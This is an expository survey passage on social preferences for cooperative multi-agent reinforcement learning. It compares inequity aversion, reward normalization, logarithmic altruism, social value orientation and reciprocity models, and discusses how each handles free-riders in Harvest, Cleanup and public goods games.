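In Wei and colleagues' pairs, both agents had the same abilities and earned the same for each apple. In many groups, abilities or earnings differ, and an inequity-averse agent can then fall behind even when everyone cooperates. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a Harvest game with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. Agents could also fire a beam that removed its target from the game for 25 steps.

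With inequity aversion (α = 3, β = 0.05), the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents ate the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalties for being behind. For example, if all ten agents ate one apple every ten steps, a low-reward agent would get 0.05 per step from apples and lose at least 1.5 per step in penalties.

But stopping increases the penalties. Under the same assumptions, one more apple would give the agent 0.5 in reward and reduce its later penalties by more than 7, because it would be less far behind. A low-reward agent that followed its preference would therefore eat as much as it could. It seems more likely that the agents failed to learn this, perhaps because penalties caused by other agents' apples made the effect of their own actions hard to detect.

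The group also may not lose when low-reward agents stop eating. An apple adds 1.5 to the collective return if a high-reward agent eats it and 0.5 otherwise, so low-reward altruists with w above 1/3 would leave an apple for a high-reward agent. However, the inequity-averse groups had lower returns than groups with the corrected preference that Demir and colleagues propose.

Another design caused open conflict. It penalizes an agent whenever the ratio of its recent rewards to the others' average departs from a target, which Demir and colleagues set to equality. Low-reward agents then fired specifically at high-reward ones, which were not free-riding but earned more per apple. Both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Reward traces faded fast enough in this experiment that 25 steps without reward would erase about 94% of a target's trace, so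 firing the beam quickly reduced the gap.

The remedy is to compare each agent's rewards with its own past rewards before comparing agents with one another. If e is an agent's current reward trace, the normalized trace is

(e − its lowest past value) / (its highest past value − its lowest past value).

Demir and colleagues illustrate the idea with two prisoners, the second of whom automatically gets five extra years because of a previous conviction. The first prisoner's sentence can range from 0 to 3 years and the second's from 5 to 8. If both cooperate, the first serves 1 year and the second serves 6. Each is then two-thirds of the way from the worst outcome to the best, so both score 0.67 and an inequity-averse agent sees no gap between them.

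They also gave stronger aversions to agents with more influence on the game and stopped requiring agents to know everyone's rewards at all times. Instead, each agent learned the normalized traces of the agents it could see, and got older estimates of the rest from those agents. With all three changes, the low-reward agents went back to collecting apples, and the agents with an equality target no longer singled out better-paid ones. Returns rose in both cases. The corrected preferences also led to faster cooperation in Coins, where one agent earned more per coin than the other. Because the researchers made the changes together, the main results do not show how much of the improvement came from normalization.

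### What a free-rider could gain from normalization

Normalization makes an agent ignore a lead that comes from a better role, but it can also hide a lead that comes from free-riding. Suppose a free-rider's trace stays near 4 and a contributor's stays near 1, each near its own maximum. Both normalized traces are then near 1. An agent that compared the original traces would see a gap of about 3 and might withdraw or punish, but an agent that compares normalized traces has no reason to do either.

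A single burst of rewards could help the free-rider even more. If the free-rider's trace once reached 10 and then settled at 4, its normalized trace is 0.4. A contributor whose trace is 1 and has never exceeded 1.25 has a normalized trace of 0.8. The contributor seems to be ahead even though it earns a quarter as much, and its aversion to being ahead could lead it to give up still more.

The prisoner example does not have this weakness, because it measures each payoff against the full range possible for that role. If one prisoner defects against a cooperator, the defector scores 1 and the cooperator scores 0, regardless of which one has the previous conviction. But the designer must know each role's range in advance. A range based on past rewards includes only payoffs the agent has already received, so a free-rider that has never cooperated has no record of what it would earn by cooperating.

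The free-rider might also be able to lie. In Demir and colleagues' procedure, each agent calculates its own normalized trace, and the agents that can see it use that number and later pass it on without checking it. All agents in the experiments followed the procedure and none was a committed free-rider, so the results don't show how well contributors would fare alongside one that underreported its trace.

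## Altruism that depends on payoffs or on conduct

Normalizing rewards keeps an agent from reacting against a cooperator whose role earns more reward, but it can also hide a free-rider's advantage. Ideally, an agent would react only against the free-rider.

Suppose three players in the four-player public goods game start with 20 units each. The fourth is either a free-rider, who starts with 20 and keeps them, or a lucky contributor, who starts with 40 and contributes 20, the most the rules allow. If the other three contribute, the fourth player ends up 20 units ahead of each of them in both cases. An inequity-averse agent with α = 1 and β = 0.8 withdraws in both cases, while an altruist with w = 0.6 contributes in both.

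### Less weight on those who are ahead

Charness and Rabin propose that people care about everyone, but most about whoever is worst off. An agent with this preference puts less weight on someone who is ahead of it than on someone who is behind, but the weight never becomes negative. For a group, the utility is

U = (1 − q) × own payoff + q × [δ × lowest payoff in the group + (1 − δ) × sum of all payoffs],

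where q is the agent's concern for the group and δ is the share of that concern reserved for the worst-off member. At δ = 0, the agent is an ordinary altruist with w = q.

In the four-player game, a contribution costs the agent 12 and raises the collective return by 12. If at least one other player contributes, it also raises the lowest payoff by 8. In that case, the agent contributes if q is at least 3/(6 − δ), which lies between 0.5 and 0.6. If nobody else contributes, contributing would make the agent the worst-off player, so it contributes only if q(1 − δ) is at least 0.5.

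An agent with q = 0.7 and δ = 0.5 therefore subsidizes one or two free-riders but not three. It keeps contributing in those cases because stopping would leave its fellow contributors even worse off. It also contributes alongside the lucky contributor. It has no direct motive to punish a free-rider, since the fine would lower both the collective return and the punisher's own payoff, which is already among the lowest.

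Charness and Rabin's experiments suggest that most people are not strongly averse to being behind. In two-player games, the average estimated weight v on the other's payoff was 0.42 for someone who is ahead and 0.02 for someone who is behind. A person with these weights would give up 1 unit when ahead if the other gained at least 1.4, but when behind would barely care what the other earned.

### Altruism toward the logarithm of payoffs

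Another way to give less weight to the rich is to take the logarithm of every payoff before adding them up. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* uses the utility

U = log(own payoff) + w × (sum of the logarithms of the others' payoffs).

This is the limit of Wei and colleagues' combined preference as ρ approaches zero. An extra unit counts for less the more its recipient already has. With one free-rider in the four-player game, the agent's contribution raises the payoff of each of the other two contributors from 16 to 24 and the free-rider's from 36 to 44. Each gains 8, but the agent values the free-rider's gain about half as much as a contributor's (0.20 compared with 0.41).

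The table shows the lowest w at which an agent contributes.

| The other three players | Logarithmic altruist | Ordinary altruist |
|---|---|---|
| Three contributors | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Two contributors and one free-rider | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Two contributors and the lucky contributor | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| One contributor and two free-riders | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Three free-riders | 0.91 | 0.5 |

One free-rider hardly changes the logarithmic altruist's behavior, although few such agents would contribute alone. The lucky contributor discourages contributions more than the free-rider does because it is richer. At w = 0.42, the altruist would subsidize the free-rider but stop contributing alongside the lucky contributor, which is the opposite of what a designer would want.

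In two-player dilemmas, the paper derives the altruism needed to sustain mutual cooperation. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if

w ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S).

The same reasoning gives a condition for cooperating with a defector, w ≥ log(P/S) / log(T/P).

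Adding 1 to each of the prisoner's dilemma payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives 6, 4, 2 and 1, for which these thresholds are 0.29 and 0.63. An agent with w = 0.5 therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. An ordinary altruist with the same weight does the reverse.

But the result depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 instead of 1 to every payoff changes the thresholds to 0.55 and 0.31, so the logarithmic altruist with w = 0.5 cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. Adding a constant never changes the choices of an ordinary altruist or an inequity-averse agent. A designer who uses logarithms therefore has to choose the zero point carefully. The paper's formal definition subtracts the lowest possible payoff first, but its analysis of these games assumes that all payoffs are positive.

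The paper also reports results for groups of seven agents trained in Cleanup. With w = 1, agents with the logarithmic preference collected about 120 apples per 100-step episode, while agents trained on team reward collected about 40. Under team reward, two agents ate the apples while the other five cleaned or did nothing.

As in Wei and colleagues' Cleanup, the shortfall under team reward must come from a failure to learn. The logarithm may have made learning easier. When an agent learns from another agent's rewards, the method divides those rewards by the other agent's expected return, so the rewards of successful agents obscure less of the learner's own experience. Among the logarithmic altruists, groups with w = 0.7 did best and those with w = 1 did worst.

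All agents in a group had the same preference, so the experiment did not include a selfish free-rider. According to the paper, apples regrew too quickly for seven agents to put much pressure on the supply.

### A target ratio of rewards

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a target for how rewards should be divided. They call it "social value orientation", a term psychologists use for how people prefer to share resources between themselves and others. An agent computes an angle from the rewards it observes:

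angle = arctan(average of the others' rewards / own reward).

In McKee and colleagues' model, an angle represents how reward is split between an agent and the others. The agent's utility is its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the difference between this angle and its target. With a target of 0°, the agent wants all the reward for itself; with 90°, it wants the others to have it all; and with 45°, it wants to earn as much as the others do on average. A 45° target is therefore a preference for equality, and they compare it to inequity aversion.

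In the four-player game, an agent beside one free-rider observes an angle of 52° if it contributes and 32° if it withdraws. Contributing keeps the angle closer to 45°, because the angle depends on the others' average and withdrawing pushes two of them far behind. The agent contributes if the penalty is at least 2.1 units per degree, compared with 0.7 when everyone else contributes. Beside the lucky contributor, the penalty must be at least 2.5, so this agent, too, is slightly less willing to contribute beside a lucky contributor than beside a free-rider.

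Agents with higher target angles are easier to exploit. At 75°, an agent wants the others to earn 3.7 times as much as it does, so when a free-rider earns more than the agent, the group moves closer to the target.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played five at a time. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. An equality of 1 again means equal rewards.

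| Targets in the population | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −10 | 0.16 | 588 | 0.90 |
| All 45° | 1 | 0.54 | 666 | 0.97 |
| All 90° | 564 | 0.41 | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,168 | 0.76 |

Agents with a 45° target earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so a group that splits a small reward equally meets the target as well as one that splits a large reward equally. When all agents had a 90° target, most of them worked for the group and a few ended up with most of the rewards, even though no agent aimed to collect rewards for itself. Populations with a mix of targets divided the work and the rewards more evenly.

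The comparison may be unfair to the 45° agents, because McKee and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by testing only agents with a 90° target. They did not test any of the populations against a committed free-rider.

Some later work uses the same name for a different preference. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents on

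own reward × cos(angle) + average of the others' rewards × sin(angle).

This is unconditional altruism. With two players, w is the tangent of the angle, so an angle of 45° means w = 1 rather than a preference for equality.

Their experiment shows how a selfish learner responds to fixed weights. They trained agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in a multi-step prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. These angles correspond to weights of −0.27, 0, 1.7 and 3.7. All four weights are outside the range from 1/4 to 2/3, where an altruist's choice in this game depends on its partner's, and the agents learned unconditional strategies, as expected. A selfish learner trained with all four then learned to defect against everyone, since none made cooperation worthwhile.

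### Responding to what someone did

The preferences described so far depend only on how much each player earns. People also care how a situation came about, as one of Charness and Rabin's experiments shows. Participants could choose 400 units for each player, or 375 for themselves and 750 for the other player. About half (48% in Barcelona and 50% in Berkeley) gave up 25 units to help the other player, even though this left them with less than the other player.

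In another version, the other player had first turned down 550 for each of them, apparently hoping to get 750. Only 7% of participants in Barcelona and 18% in Berkeley chose to help. Their two options were the same as before, so no preference over these payoffs alone can explain the change.

Selfish conduct mainly led people to withdraw their help. Across all the two-player games where participants could help at their own expense, they did so 44% of the time if the other player had made no earlier move and 11% of the time if that player had acted selfishly. When the game allowed participants to harm the other player, the share who did so rose only from 13% to 19%. Participants helped 36% of the time after a generous move, so kindness did not increase help.

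In a three-player game, people also directed their response at the player who had just acted greedily. One player always received 400 and decided how to divide money between the greedy player and the third player. The greedy player got the smaller amount in 83% of cases.

Charness and Rabin's full model gives each player a demerit score for selfish conduct, and others put less weight on that player's payoff as the score rises. In the simplest case, an altruist ignores the payoffs of free-riders. If one player in the four-player game free-rides, a contribution still costs the altruist 12 but counts as benefiting only the other two players, by a total of 16, so the weight needed to contribute rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An altruist with w = 0.6 would stop contributing in that case, but would still contribute alongside the lucky contributor, who has done nothing wrong.

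Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, makes the weight depend on the other player's character instead. Player i's weight on player j's payoff is

(aᵢ + λaⱼ) / (1 + λ),

where a is a player's altruism, between −1 and 1, and λ is how much the other player's altruism matters. Players cannot see one another's altruism, so they infer it from behavior. At λ = 0, the weight is fixed.

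An agent with a = 0.55 and λ = 1 puts a weight of 0.55 on a contributor and 0.275 on a free-rider if it believes that contributors are as altruistic as itself and free-riders are selfish (a = 0). The table compares how much contributing changes each agent's utility when the rest of the group is two ordinary contributors and one of the two test characters.

| Agent | With the free-rider | With the lucky contributor |
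|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse (α = 1, β = 0.8) | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Altruist (w = 0.6) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Altruist that ignores free-riders (w = 0.6) | −2.4 | 2.4 |
| Levine's preference (a = 0.55, λ = 1) | −1.0 | 1.2 |

The last two agents distinguish the free-rider from the lucky contributor, although both characters are 20 ahead. But each of the other two contributors still loses 8 when these agents withdraw.

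The agent with Levine's preference would not pay 1 unit to remove 3 from the free-rider. Doing so requires a weight of −1/3 or lower on the free-rider's payoff, and the agent's weight cannot fall below −0.225, however spiteful it believes the free-rider to be. Weights in Levine's model never reach −1, so nobody with this preference would pay 1 unit to remove 1 from someone else. Many people do pay for punishment that cannot reduce the gap in payoffs, so the model does not fully capture human retaliation.

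Levine argues that fixed weights cannot explain behavior in the ultimatum game. Responders rejected so many offers that many of them would have to be quite spiteful, but people that spiteful would have demanded more as proposers than proposers actually did. Even fairly mild people may reject a large demand if they take it as a sign that the proposer is spiteful.

Levine chose somewhat arbitrarily among the values that fit the ultimatum data, using λ = 0.45 and three types of people: 28% with a = 0.29, 52% with a = −0.22 and 20% with a = −0.9. The value 0.29 comes from the last move of a second game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take most of a growing sum. The same values also fit the earlier moves of that game well and were roughly consistent with total contributions in a public goods experiment, but they did not explain why most contributors gave only part of what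 they had.

The estimates are a poor guide to how people behave because they imply an implausible amount of spite. If they were right, 72% of people would pay at least 20 cents to make an average stranger lose a dollar, yet few of Charness and Rabin's participants paid to reduce someone else's payoff. A designer can avoid such spite in agents by giving them a positive a.

### Judging intentions

In other models, players respond to whether an action was fair, without inferring anything about the other player's character. In Rabin's 1993 model, as Levine summarizes it, the weight a player puts on another's payoff depends on whether the other player gave them more or less than a fair amount. The fair amount lies between the best and worst efficient payoffs the other player could have given them.

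Suppose three players in the four-player game contribute. The fourth can give each of them 32 by contributing or 24 by free-riding. If the fair amount is the midpoint, 28, a free-rider gives each of them 4 too little and earns a negative weight, while a contributor gives each of them 4 more than is fair and earns a positive one. A player with nothing to contribute has no choice, so the others have no reason to judge it unkind if they know its situation.

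Falk and Fischbacher's theory of reciprocity combines intentions with inequity aversion. In the 1998 version that Charness and Rabin describe, a player resents someone who is ahead and refuses to share, but not someone who merely refuses to fall behind. Defecting against a cooperator would therefore provoke retaliation, but defecting against a defector would not. Without this distinction, a group of agents that withdraw from free-riders might treat one another's withdrawal as a new offense.

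Models based on intentions are hard to build into a learning agent because the agent has to know what options the other player had and, in Rabin's model, form beliefs about what the other player expected to happen. Levine's model needs no definition of fairness because it depends only on whether the other player is generally nice, but the agent still has to infer this from behavior.

### An agent that switches between altruism and spite

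*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta et al., 2026) offers a simpler way to respond to conduct in two-player games. Its agent never sees its partner's rewards. The agent learns to estimate its own future reward for each combination of actions, and to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions. It then swaps the roles and uses its own estimates to guess how well the partner will do.

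The agent uses this guess to learn two policies. The cooperative policy is altruistic because it adds the partner's estimated reward to the agent's own, while the defecting policy is spiteful because it subtracts that estimate.

To choose between the policies, the agent keeps a running total of how much its partner has let it down:

1. It calculates the reward it would expect if the partner acted as the agent's own cooperative policy would.
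2. It subtracts the reward it expects given what the partner actually did.
3. It adds the difference to the running total, which cannot fall below zero.
4. If the total passes a threshold, it uses the defecting policy for a fixed number of steps. It then resets the total and cooperates again.

Like LASE, which gives rewards to helpful co-players, this method compares a partner's action with a baseline and ignores what the partner earns. So a partner that gets ahead by luck doesn't trigger the defecting policy.

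Morri and colleagues paired the agent with a selfish learner in repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma and a stag hunt. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were 4, 3, 1 and 0. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.

| Game | Always altruistic agent earns | Its selfish partner earns | Total with switching | Total for two selfish learners | Highest possible total |
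|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.99 | 2 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.98 | 4 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 | 16.8 | 14 | 20 |

When the agent always used its cooperative policy, the selfish learner exploited it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent earned less than the payoff of 1 it would have received under mutual defection. When the agent switched between its two policies, the selfish learner came to cooperate almost all the time in that game, and both players benefited. The switching totals in the table are for agents that learned both policies while playing. Agents that had learned the policies beforehand did at least as well.

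This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can be altruistic toward cooperators and still change how a free-rider behaves. It applies to free-riders that learn. A partner that always defects would gain a little each time the agent returned to cooperation. For example, an agent that took two rounds to react and then defected for eight would average 0.8 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1 if it always defected.

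Switching was less useful in a small version of Cleanup with two agents. The total return was 14 for two selfish learners, 16 for a selfish learner and a switching agent, and 18 for a selfish learner and an agent that always cooperated. The results varied too much between runs to rank the last two pairs confidently. The switching agent responded to its partner mainly by temporarily disabling it, which also stopped the partner from cleaning.

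The method also relies on having only one partner. With several, the agent would have to work out who was responsible for a bad outcome and respond without harming the others. Morri and colleagues leave this for future work.

### The cost of misjudging others

An agent that responds to conduct can mistake an innocent player for a free-rider. In Molenmaker and colleagues' experiment, players had nothing to contribute in 15% of rounds, and the others could not see this. If one in ten players with an endowment free-rides, an agent that treats everyone who contributes nothing as a free-rider is wrong about 64% of them. If half of those with an endowment free-ride, it is wrong about 26%. Such mistakes therefore make up a larger share of accusations in groups where more people cooperate.

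An agent can reduce these errors by acting on probabilities. With a = 0.55 and λ = 1, an agent with Levine's preference that knew these rates would keep contributing in the first case and withdraw in the second. But in a new group, it might have to learn how common free-riding is by being exploited.

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the harm caused by misjudgment in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers. Language-model agents gathered plants, hunted, shared food, robbed one another and had children, who inherited their parents' moral type. Universal agents cared about everyone, and reciprocal agents cared only about those who cared about others in the same way. Kin-focused agents cared about their families, and selfish agents cared only about themselves.

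Each run began with two agents of each type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

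When agents could not see one another's types, universal agents survived in all four runs and reciprocal agents in two. Zhou and colleagues explain that reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and lost potential partners. Universal agents did not have to judge anyone, and others had no reason to misread their behavior.

Four runs are too few to establish that universal agents have an advantage. If both types had the same chance of surviving, and survived independently of each other, a difference at least this large would occur about 43% of the time. The results also do not show that hiding types harmed reciprocal agents, which survived in two of the four runs with hidden types and two of the eight baseline runs. Zhou and colleagues write that universal agents led when communication was limited, but by their own counts reciprocal agents led, three to two.

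The free-riders in this simulation were also fairly easy to recognize. Selfish agents could be identified by their attacks and robberies. Kin-focused agents were harder to identify because their generosity toward relatives looked like general cooperation until others had known them for a while. In the baseline, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents, used what they saved to raise more children, and survived more often than any other type.
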